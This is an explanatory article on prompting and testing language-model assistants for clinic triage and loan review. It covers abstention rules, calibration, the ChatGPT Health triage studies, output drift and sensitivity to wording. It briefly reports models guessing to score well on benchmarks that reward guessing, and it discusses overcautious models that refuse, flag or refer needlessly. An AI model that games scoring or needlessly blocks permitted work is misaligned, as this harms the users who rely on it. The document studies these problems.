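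An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" can produce a long list of questions, since something is nearly always unclear. It is better to tell the model to ask only when different answers would lead to different advice. If a patient with a sore knee wants to take ibuprofen, the model needs to know whether she has kidney disease, because that changes the advice. If a patient's chest has felt tight since the morning, she should call an ambulance whether or not the pain spreads to her arm, so the model should tell her to call at once and not ask about her arm.

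The bank can apply this test by calculation. Suppose the payslip in the earlier example shows $2,400 but not whether the employer pays every two weeks or twice a month. Monthly income is then $5,200 or $4,800, and with monthly debt payments of $1,980 the debt-to-income ratio is 38.1% or 41.3%. The 40% limit lies between them, so somebody has to ask how often the employer pays. If the debt payments were $1,500, the ratio would be 28.8% or 31.3%. Both are within the limit, so the program could record the range without delaying the application.

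### A rule for when to abstain

When nobody can supply a missing fact in time, asking doesn't help, and the model has to either answer or abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models tend to answer rather than abstain because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave credit only for correct answers. On such a test, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score.

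Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose that test instructions should state how confident the model needs to be. Call this threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

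p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so the expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain when it doesn't.

With t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. If a model is 85% likely to be right, answering would average 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points, so it should abstain. At 95%, answering would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 points, so it should answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2.

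It is more useful for a clinic or a bank to apply the rule in reverse and calculate the confidence threshold from the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is c times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 gives 50%, and a penalty of 99 gives 99%. Kalai and colleagues considered it impractical for a general benchmark to reflect real harms, because these depend on the task and the users. A clinic knows both, so it can set different thresholds for questions about opening hours and drug doses.

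But the formula treats abstaining as harmless, and NOHARM showed, with a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing, that it isn't. Suppose passing a question to a clinician delays the reply by a day, and the clinic counts that delay as a loss of 2 points. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering is 10p − 9, which exceeds −2 when p is above 0.7, so the delay lowers the threshold for answering from 90% to 70%. For a possible heart attack, delay is so dangerous that the draft should include the emergency advice however uncertain the diagnosis.

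### Whether the model's confidence means anything

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Geduk and colleagues asked their five models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 100. With neutral questions, the ratings averaged 89.6% and accuracy was 58.8%. Under the 90% rule, a model that answered every question with that accuracy would average 0.588 − 0.412 × 9, or about −3.1 points per question, which is worse than if it never answered.

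Expected calibration error is a common measure of this problem. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The five models together scored 0.309 with neutral questions. With the false specialist opinion, confidence fell to 76.7% but accuracy fell further, and the score rose to 0.412.

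Consistent overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If a clinic finds that answers rated 95% are right 80% of the time and those rated 85% are right half the time, it can use the measured rates instead of the stated ones. However, this requires correct answers to get higher ratings than wrong ones. With neutral questions, correct answers were rated only 3.5 points higher on average. With the false specialist opinion, the ratings did not differ significantly, so no cut-off would have separated correct answers from wrong ones. In the aripiprazole experiment, confidence also stayed high when accuracy dropped to 1%.

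The evidence from finance is somewhat better, though it comes from a small model. In Wang's tests on company filings, Qwen3-8B's ratings of its own answers predicted its errors better than chance. A bank could therefore use such ratings to decide which files to check first, but not which to leave unchecked.

A team can test whether a confidence threshold works by trying several, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. It could ask the model the same 1,000 questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and at 90% fewer than a tenth of its answers should be wrong. If a higher threshold makes the model decline another 300 questions but the error rate among its answers stays the same, the model is withholding right and wrong answers at the same rate.

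Until a model passes such a test, it is safer to tell it to decline under conditions that a person or a program can check, such as when the record contains no kidney test dated within the past year. An instruction like "Decline if you are less than 90% confident" relies on a number that may mean little.

### What caution costs

Warning a model about a rare problem produces many false alarms, even when the model is fairly good at spotting it. Suppose again that 100 of the clinic's 10,000 messages contain a false premise. With a cautionary prompt, the model flags 90 of them, but also 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, so a clinician would check six or seven flags for each real problem found. Omar and colleagues put a made-up detail in every case, so their study couldn't measure how often their cautionary prompt would make a model question a real test or illness.

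Some models are cautious without being told to be, like those in Kopka and Feufel's study that nearly always recommended seeing a doctor. Each needless referral takes an appointment from someone else. Needless refusals can also cause delays in lending. If a model declines to read an unusual but readable payslip, the applicant might wait a week while the bank asks for a document it already has.

Warnings only help if people act on them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which a model checked clinicians' notes and raised red alerts about information that seemed wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the model's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6%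 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

These figures don't explain why the clinicians didn't follow the advice. They may have been short of time or drugs, or have stopped paying attention to alerts after seeing too many. Whatever the reason, good warnings often didn't change what happened, and a prompt that adds weaker ones would probably make the problem worse. The clinic should count needless flags and referrals as errors of commission, usually mild ones, and set a limit on them as well.

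### Rules for the two assistants

The clinic could add these lines to the patient-message assistant's prompt:

> Accept the patient's description of symptoms. Treat any diagnosis, test, medicine or advice from another person as unconfirmed until you find it in the record. If the record omits or contradicts it, tell the clinician in the note, and do not base advice on it. If a missing fact would change the advice, ask the patient for it in the draft. Ask no more than two questions. If the patient wants to change a prescribed dose, or the record and advice sheets do not settle a medical question, write "CLINICIAN TO ANSWER" and the reason in place of the advice. Always give emergency advice first when a symptom calls for it, even if someone has told the patient not to worry.

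The first line limits the model's doubt to claims it can check. A general instruction to be sceptical might lead it to play down a symptom, which could cause under-triage. The last line covers a patient who writes, "My chest is tight again, but my cardiologist said it's only anxiety." The cardiologist may have been right last time, but the model can't know whether this episode is the same. The draft should tell the patient to call emergency services, and the note should mention the cardiologist's opinion.

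The bank could add these lines to the loan assistant's prompt:

> List opinions about the applicant separately, with the name of the person who gave them, and do not use them as evidence. If a document omits a required fact or has two possible meanings, write the question the officer should ask and name a document that would answer it. If you cannot read a page, or two documents seem to belong to different people, write "REFER TO OFFICER" and the reason.

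This covers opinions left in the file after the software removes the broker's letter. The bank's program then calculates the ratio for each possible meaning and sends the question to the officer only if the results fall on different sides of the limit.

The phrases in capitals let ordinary software recognise an abstention and act on it. The clinic's software could move those messages to the top of a clinician's queue and alert a second person if nobody opens them within an hour. Without this routing, the patient would get no reply. Clinicians could also mark whether each message needed their attention, so the clinic could see which of its conditions for declining are too broad.

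## Fixing the form of the answer and making it repeatable

If the whole answer has a fixed format, not just abstentions, software can sort patients' messages by urgency and pass an applicant's debts to the program that calculates the ratio. But a model that has to choose one of four letters may give different advice than it would if it could write freely. Researchers disagree about how much this explains a widely reported failure of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for consumers' health questions.

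### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and within weeks about 40 million people were using it every day, according to OpenAI's figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

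Every prompt asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, a confidence rating and one of four letters:

| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home |
| B | Book a doctor's appointment in the coming weeks |
| C | Be seen by a doctor in one to two days |
| D | Get emergency care immediately |

The prompt also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

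Three physicians used clinical guidelines to choose the correct letter for each case, and accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half of the cases. D was the only acceptable answer for just four cases. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of its 64 responses to them, giving the reported under-triage rate of 51.6%.

The four cases came from two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours, and using a rescue inhaler four times had only partly helped. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had early diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The tool's explanations often mentioned the danger and then played it down. One described the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

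### Changing the format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this failure came from the prompt's format. They first wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times per model in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four runs, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

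The researchers then gave six models one variant of each of the original 60 cases. They also had a language model rewrite the cases as patients' messages with the same facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Format | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, including the letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
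| Patient's message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message, letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, forced letters on patients' messages gave the best overall accuracy, and free text produced the most under-triage.

### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the explanation is how the researchers scored free text. A program can read a letter directly, but a grader has to decide which letter a paragraph of advice matches. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two automated graders and told them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

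In the DKA case without measurements, models answering in free text typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, seek care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for same-day care, so the graders had to choose between C and D. When six models answered the original wording of this case in free text, one grader counted one of the six answers as emergency care and the other counted five. Across the four emergencies, every free-text answer to a patient's message that counted as under-triage had received a C, not an A or B.

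Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent loss arises when graders convert prose into letters. That is plausible, but the models produced a new answer for each format, so asking for a letter may also have changed their recommendations. A more direct test would ask each model to choose the letter that matches the advice in each of its free-text answers, then compare those letters with the graders' choices.

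The effect of a forced letter depends on the case as well as the model. Free-text answers got perfect scores on the researchers' own asthma case but did worse than letters on the original asthma case without measurements. On that original case, models recommended emergency care in four of 12 runs with the original prompt, two of 12 with a patient's message and a forced letter, and none of 12 in free text. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for all 16 variants of the original case even though it had to give a letter.

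An earlier comparison also favoured free text, by 70.1% to 63.6%, on 17 scenarios that the researchers had generated with language models. However, it removed the system prompt and the answer format together, and some of the patients' messages left out measurements, so the result can't be attributed to free text alone.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the effect inside three small open models. Free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 points but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B by 10 points. The researchers trained probes, like the one Wang used on financial answers, to recognise emergencies from the models' internal states. Using states recorded while a model processed the patient's story, the probes ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time in either format.

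The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. Rearranging the letters also ruled out a simple preference for one position, such as MedGemma's for option A. In these small models, the format seems to affect how they turn a case into an answer more than how they process the case, although the probes can't rule out other differences.

### What four emergency cases can establish

The 64 responses behind the 51.6% figure do not represent 64 different emergencies. The ChatGPT Health study's supplement divides the under-triaged responses like this:

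| Scenario | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The failure rate was 87.5% for asthma and 15.6% for DKA, so the average is not close to either. After a referee questioned the small sample, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four emergencies with classic symptoms: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Combining all six scenarios gives 33 failures in 192 responses, or 17.2%. That figure is no better an estimate of how often the service misses real emergencies, because it also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose.

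The four cases show that ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma to wait a day or two. Its answer format can't fully explain this, because the six models in the replication had the same prompt and answer letters and recommended emergency care in all 12 runs of the asthma case with measurements. ChatGPT Health chose C, the option to wait a day or two, for the variant used in the replication and for 12 of the other 15.

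Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies (25%) in the variants they used. This rate makes the service look better than it was, because for the asthma case without measurements they happened to use the only one of 16 variants in which it had recommended emergency care.

The correct answer to the asthma case is disputed. The three physicians in the original study agreed closely across the 60 cases, and cited asthma guidelines for choosing D. The physician who audited the replication disagreed with that answer. All four were also authors on these studies, so asthma specialists who worked on neither would be better placed to settle the question.

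### How the original researchers have responded

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. But they had already answered similar criticisms from the journal's referees, one of whom suggested letting the model respond freely.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen fixed letters to make scoring reproducible and less subjective. They confirmed they had not tested other wordings, and they added to the paper's limitations that forcing the model to choose a letter might hide hedged advice. They acknowledged that the emergency sample was small but maintained that the failures were "not ambiguous" and could harm patients.

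They also argued that the service was unlikely to do better with real patients, who give less complete information. In the replication, models that had to give a letter did slightly better when the original prompts were rewritten as patients' messages, so informal wording doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. But the rewritten messages kept every fact, so the replication can't show what happens when patients leave some out.

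OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. For example, real users can answer follow-up questions, but the prompt prevented the model from asking any. In the replication, 37% of free-text answers included at least one question for the patient, and 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have. To test such advice properly, researchers would have to supply the patient's next message. Mount Sinai says the original team plans to evaluate updated versions of the service.

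### Temperature, seeds and batches

A fixed format limits the answers a model can give, but the model may still choose different ones for the same request. The temperature setting controls part of this variation. For a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, the model gave "call" a probability of 0.7 and "rest" a probability of 0.3:

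| Temperature | "Call" | "Rest" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.2, about 140 out of 10,000 such drafts would still begin by telling the patient to rest. Setting the temperature to zero removes these, but only because the better word was already more probable. If "rest" had a probability of 0.6, every draft at zero would give the bad advice.

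At temperatures above zero, the software uses a random number to choose each token. For example, it might pick "call" if the number is below 0.7 and "rest" otherwise. The random number generator always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value, called the seed, so fixing the seed repeats the series. At a temperature of zero, the software doesn't use random numbers, so the seed makes no difference.

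Neither setting fixes the probabilities, which can change slightly when the server processes the same request in a different batch. If the random number is 0.6995 and the probability of "call" falls from 0.7000 to 0.6990, the answer changes from "call" to "rest" despite the fixed seed.

Thinking Machines wrote code that adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, the model that had given 80 different answers to the request about Feynman gave 1,000 identical ones. A bank that runs its own model can use code like this, but one that rents a model depends on the vendor to use it. Some services don't let users set the temperature, and ChatGPT Health was one of them when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it.

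Retrieval can also cause variation. If two passages match equally well, the search may return them in a different order each time, which changes the prompt. The bank can prevent this by breaking ties with a fixed rule, such as sorting by document name and page number.

### Output drift in financial work

Banks may have to explain a decision to an auditor months later, so some want a model that reproduces the same text. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models for this at IBM on three tasks. The models answered questions about annual reports from Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, wrote client summaries in a fixed format, and turned ordinary questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in all.

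With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, these shares of the outputs were identical:

| Model | Annual reports | Client summaries | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen's rate for annual reports fell to 56.3%, while its summaries and SQL stayed identical. Length may be part of the reason, because a longer answer has more tokens at which two runs can diverge. If the chance of diverging were 0.1% at each token, two 20-token queries would match 98% of the time, but two 500-token answers would match only 61%.

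### Measuring the difference between two answers

Khatchadourian and Franco measured changes in wording by edit distance, the smallest number of characters that have to be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer text:

d = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

"$1.05M" and "$1.00M" each have six characters and differ in one, so d = 1/6, or about 0.17. The researchers counted outputs as identical only if d was zero, so they would count this pair as different.

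Their second measure, factual drift, is meant to ignore harmless rewording. It adds 1 if two answers cite different sources and 1 if their numbers differ by more than a tolerance:

|number₁ − number₂| > 0.05

Khatchadourian and Franco describe 0.05 as a 5% tolerance, based on the accounting idea that a small enough difference is immaterial. They also give $1.05M in place of $1.00M as an example of an error that fails this test. Whether their formula flags it depends on how the software reads the numbers:

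| Method | Difference | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of $1.00M | 5% | No, because it is not more than 5% |
| Numbers in millions | 0.05 | No, because it is not more than 0.05 |
| Numbers in dollars | 50,000 | Yes |

A 5% tolerance therefore misses the researchers' example. An ordinary program working in millions might still flag it, but only because computers store 1.05 with a tiny rounding error and calculate the difference as slightly more than 0.05. The formula for dollars is too strict, since it would flag a ten-cent difference between two totals in the millions.

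Even a correctly programmed 5% tolerance would be too loose for the loan assistant. Suppose one run gives the applicant's monthly income as $5,200 and another gives $4,940, which is 5% lower. With monthly debt payments of $1,980, the debt-to-income ratio rises from 38.1% to 40.1% and crosses the bank's 40% limit. The bank should compare extracted amounts exactly, then check separately whether any difference changes the result.

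### Whether smaller models are more repeatable

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are inherently less consistent, and recommend models with 7 to 8 billion weights for all regulated tasks. Sixteen runs are enough to show that GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently from the two small models in this experiment, because it produced only two identical outputs while the small models each produced 16, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

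Sixteen identical answers are not enough to show that the small models will always repeat themselves, because a model with a 10% chance of departing from its usual answer would still produce 16 identical answers 18.5% of the time. The results also varied erratically with the number of simultaneous requests. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen's rate for annual reports was 56% with one request, 94% with four and 56% with 16.

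The experiment can't isolate the effect of model size, because the models differed in other ways. Qwen ran on a local computer and the others on IBM's cloud. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model of its size, and it writes out reasoning before it answers, so small differences can grow over a longer text. Llama, with about nine times as many weights as Granite, matched it on two of the three tasks.

The Thinking Machines result is stronger evidence against the conclusion. The model tested had 235 billion weights, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B, and it became fully repeatable once the engineers removed the effect of batching. A fair test of size would compare models of different sizes from one family on the same server with the same settings.

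### Identical wording and correct decisions

Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. A model that leaves the same student loan out of every summary would score 100%. Wang's small models repeated many of their wrong answers every time.

Correct answers can also have different wording. Compare "Do not take ibuprofen" with two other drafts:

| Other draft | Meaning | Normalised edit distance |
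|---|---|---|
| "Do take ibuprofen" | Opposite | 4/21 = 0.19 |
| "Avoid ibuprofen" | Same | 10/21 = 0.48 |

The dangerous draft is much closer in wording to the original than the harmless one is. A clinic should therefore compare the advice and the level of urgency across runs, rather than the text. These comparisons don't measure how answers change when patients word the same problem differently, which needs a separate test.

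Khatchadourian and Franco quote the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as asking for "consistent and traceable decision-making". A bank can meet much of that aim without making the model give the same output every time. If the bank saves the prompt, the documents, the model's version and the extracted fields, an auditor can read what the model produced at the time and rerun the bank's program on the saved fields to get exactly the same ratio. Consistency still matters when the model extracts those fields, because two applicants with the same finances should get the same result.

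### An output form for the patient-message assistant

Many vendors let customers enforce a schema, which is a list of fields and the values each may contain. As the model writes, the software blocks any token that would break the schema. This ensures that a field such as urgency contains a permitted value, though that value may still be wrong.

The clinic could use these fields, in this order:

| Field | Contents |
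|---|---|
| Urgent symptoms | Every symptom that could need emergency or same-day care, in the patient's words, or "none" |
| Explanation | Free text for the clinician: the reasons for the urgency, the advice sheets used, conflicting documents and unconfirmed claims |
| Urgency | "Emergency now", "today", "within two days", "routine appointment", "no appointment" or "unclear" |
| What would change the urgency | Free text: any missing fact or change in symptoms that would lead to different advice |
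| Draft reply | The message to the patient, or "CLINICIAN TO ANSWER" and the reason |

The "today" value fills the gap that caused trouble for the graders in the replication. The form also has room for conditional advice, but the clinic's software still needs one level of urgency to sort the messages. The prompt should therefore include a rule for choosing it:

> If the urgency depends on something the patient has to check, choose the most urgent level that could apply and give the condition in the next field. Use "unclear" only if the message does not contain enough information to choose a level. The explanation, urgency and draft reply must agree.

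For a patient with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty and nauseated but gives no glucose or ketone reading, the urgency would be "emergency now". The message would go to the top of the queue, and the draft could tell the patient to test at once and explain when to go to the emergency department. Waiting for a clinician to check the draft could be dangerous, so the software should alert someone immediately, as it should when the urgency is "unclear".

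The explanation comes before the urgency so that the clinician can see the reasons for it. This order is not known to improve accuracy. The original ChatGPT Health prompt also asked for the explanation first, and in the replication, models that gave only a letter did slightly better, although they were answering reworded messages. If the explanation mentions a dangerous sign but the urgency is "routine appointment", the clinician should treat the conflict as a warning.

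The form leaves out a confidence rating because such ratings have been poor indicators of errors in triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of ratings were "high", including those for all 23 under-triaged emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, within a given case, ChatGPT Health's confidence did not predict whether its answer was right.

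The clinic has to test the form with its own model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried a longer instruction that told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needed care, then choose one of four outcomes. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy with it, compared with 86.7% when it gave only a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. They ran each case only once with the longer instruction, but Gemini's 15-point drop is large enough to rule out using such an instruction with it without further tests.

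The software that reads the answers also needs testing. An early version of the researchers' program misread answers with formatting such as bold type, and wrongly recorded some as too urgent. If the clinic's software can't read a field, it should pass the message to a clinician instead of guessing the value.

### An output form for the loan assistant

The loan assistant's form should keep facts separate from interpretation, so that the bank's program can use the facts directly:

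| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Income and debts | One row per item: amount as printed, payment period, document, page and line label, plus the lender and account number for a debt |
| Missed payments | Date, lender, amount and source |
| Missing documents | Each required document that is not in the file |
| Opinions | Each opinion about the applicant and the name of the person who gave it |
| Questions for the officer | Each missing or ambiguous fact, its possible meanings and a document that would settle it |
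| Explanation | Free text: anything relevant to the application that does not fit another field |
| Status | "Complete" or "REFER TO OFFICER", with the reason |

Fields for amounts need to allow "not found" as a value. If the schema accepted only numbers, a model that couldn't find the applicant's income would have to invent a figure or enter zero, and the program might treat either as real.

The free explanation protects against omissions caused by the form itself. Suppose an employer's letter says that the applicant's contract ends in March. The income field would correctly show $2,400 every two weeks, and every other field could be complete, but the officer would not learn that the income may soon stop. The prompt could add:

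> Use the explanation for any fact that has no field of its own but could affect the applicant's income, debts or ability to repay. Give its source. Do not judge whether the bank should approve the loan.

The program should calculate the ratio from the income and debt fields alone and show the officer the explanation beside the result. If the explanation contains an amount that is missing from those fields, the program should hold the file until the officer checks whether the model left out a debt.

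## Preventing wording and personal details from changing the decision

A model's loan summary can fill every field of the bank's form and still cast doubt on an applicant's documents only because of where the applicant lives. A patient who types badly might get a lower urgency level than one who describes the same symptoms in tidy sentences. Each answer can look reasonable by itself, so a team can find such errors only by comparing the model's answers for inputs that differ in a single detail.

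### Sorting the details and testing them in pairs

The team first has to decide which details should affect the answer:

| Assistant | Should matter | Should not matter | Depends on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | Symptoms, kidney disease, blood thinners | Spelling, politeness, occupation in most cases | Sex, age, country of birth |
| Loan summaries | Income, debts, missed payments | The applicant's name or race, the racial make-up of the area | Address |

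Sex is irrelevant to most advice about a sprained ankle, but a woman with sudden pain in her lower abdomen may need a pregnancy test. A bank reviewing a mortgage application needs the address to identify the property, but the address also gives clues about the applicant's race.

In a paired test, the team copies a case, changes one detail and runs both versions in separate conversations. If it changes two details at once, it can't tell which one changed the answer. The team also needs to test details that should change the answer. For example, the assistant fails if adding a blood thinner to the record doesn't change its advice on a blow to the head.

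Suppose the bank runs 1,000 loan files in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name. The assistant refers 60 files to the officer only under name A and 20 only under name B. The decision changes in 80 files, so the flip rate is 8%, and the gap in referral rates between the names is 4 percentage points. If each count were 40, the gap would be zero but the flip rate would still be 8%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two counts.

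The bank should also run some identical files twice. If the decision changes for 3% of them, the name probably accounts for only about five of the eight percentage points.

### The same odds described as a gain or a loss

A surgeon can describe the same operation as having an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure. Psychologists call this framing, and it often affects people's choices. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether framing also affects models' advice. It used 240 invented decisions about healthcare, finance, careers and legal rights, such as whether to accept a treatment or make an investment. Each decision had four versions, with the chance of a good outcome ranging from 20% to 80%. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

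Across seven models, the answer changed in 32.41% of pairs when the prompt gave the chance of missing the good outcome instead of the chance of getting it:

| Model | Pairs with a different answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.33% |
| GPT-5 | 33.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.81% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.58% |

The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32 of the scenarios and found a rate of 36.81%. The rate was probably higher in this smaller test because GPT-4o-mini, the most sensitive model, made up a third of it, compared with a seventh of the larger one.

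Rewriting the 32 scenarios in a conversational style left the rate at about 34%. Repeated runs of the same conversational prompt gave different answers only 7.12% of the time, so random variation explains little of the effect. Claude had changed its answers less often than Gemini in the main test, but in the conversational test it changed them in 32.0% of pairs, compared with 14.1% for Gemini. A clinic therefore can't choose a model based on its score on prompts worded differently from the clinic's own.

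Models switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of pairs, so a test that counted only these reversals would have missed about 98% of the changes. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", and the most common was from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt emphasised failure. That change can still matter to a patient, who has a reason to talk to a clinician after an "uncertain" answer but may not ask further after a "no".

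Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced the rate from 34% to 22.83%. Putting both probabilities into the prompt in a standard form reduced it to 6.68%, about the same as the disagreement between repeated runs. This probably worked better because it makes the two versions of the prompt almost identical.

The clinic can do the same in its advice sheets by writing that a treatment works for 80 people in 100 and fails for 20. This should make the drafts more consistent, but the experiment can't show that it makes them better, because most of its scenarios had no single correct answer.

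### How patients write

Patients' messages are harder to standardise, and a test of rewording needs versions that mean the same thing. Software that measures text similarity may give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", which have opposite meanings.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked whether rewording medical exam questions changed their meaning. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten rewordings of each of 200 questions. Three models trained to recognise logical implication then compared each rewording with the original, and at least two had to find that each text implied the other. After further checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

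The researchers gave these reworded questions to 16 small open models. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 7–17% of rewordings changed the answer. Between 15% and 37% of questions went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, under at least one rewording. The second range is higher because each question had about nine chances to change, and it would probably rise further with more rewordings. This range matters to a hospital because its patients will use far more than nine wordings.

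Rephrasing the question and replacing medical terms with everyday words changed the most answers, while expanding abbreviations changed few. Extra medical training did not reliably make answers more stable. Compressing a model to save memory sometimes made them less stable. On one set of questions, compression raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that changed from 12% to 20%, so a hospital that plans to use a compressed model should test that version.

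In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested changes closer to the variation in messages a clinic receives. They took health questions posted on Reddit and invented messages from cancer patients, leaving out cases in which gender was medically relevant. They altered the typing, tone or gender cues, gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4, and recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

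This table shows how the changes affected advice on managing at home. The figures are percentage points above the variation between repeated runs of the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly moved towards home care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colloquial tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
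| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because errors in one direction offset corrections in the other. After most of the changes, women were also more likely than men to be wrongly advised against seeing a clinician. When the researchers removed the gender cues and had each model predict the patient's gender, the advice still differed by predicted gender. The models may have been responding to other features of the messages that they associate with gender.

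A language model rewrote these messages in different tones, and a dramatic version could make a symptom sound more serious, which would give the model giving advice a good reason to change it. To check for this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had ten physicians judge the cases, with no physician seeing two versions of the same one. They then looked only at cases where the majority's advice was the same for both versions.

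In those cases, changes to tone and gender cues still lowered the models' accuracy, by 1.3 points for MedGemma 27B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 32B. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had picked cases on which physicians were stable. That stability does make it less likely that the models lost accuracy because the changes altered the symptoms described. A clinic could use the same method by showing the two versions of a message to different clinicians and dropping the pair if their advice differs.

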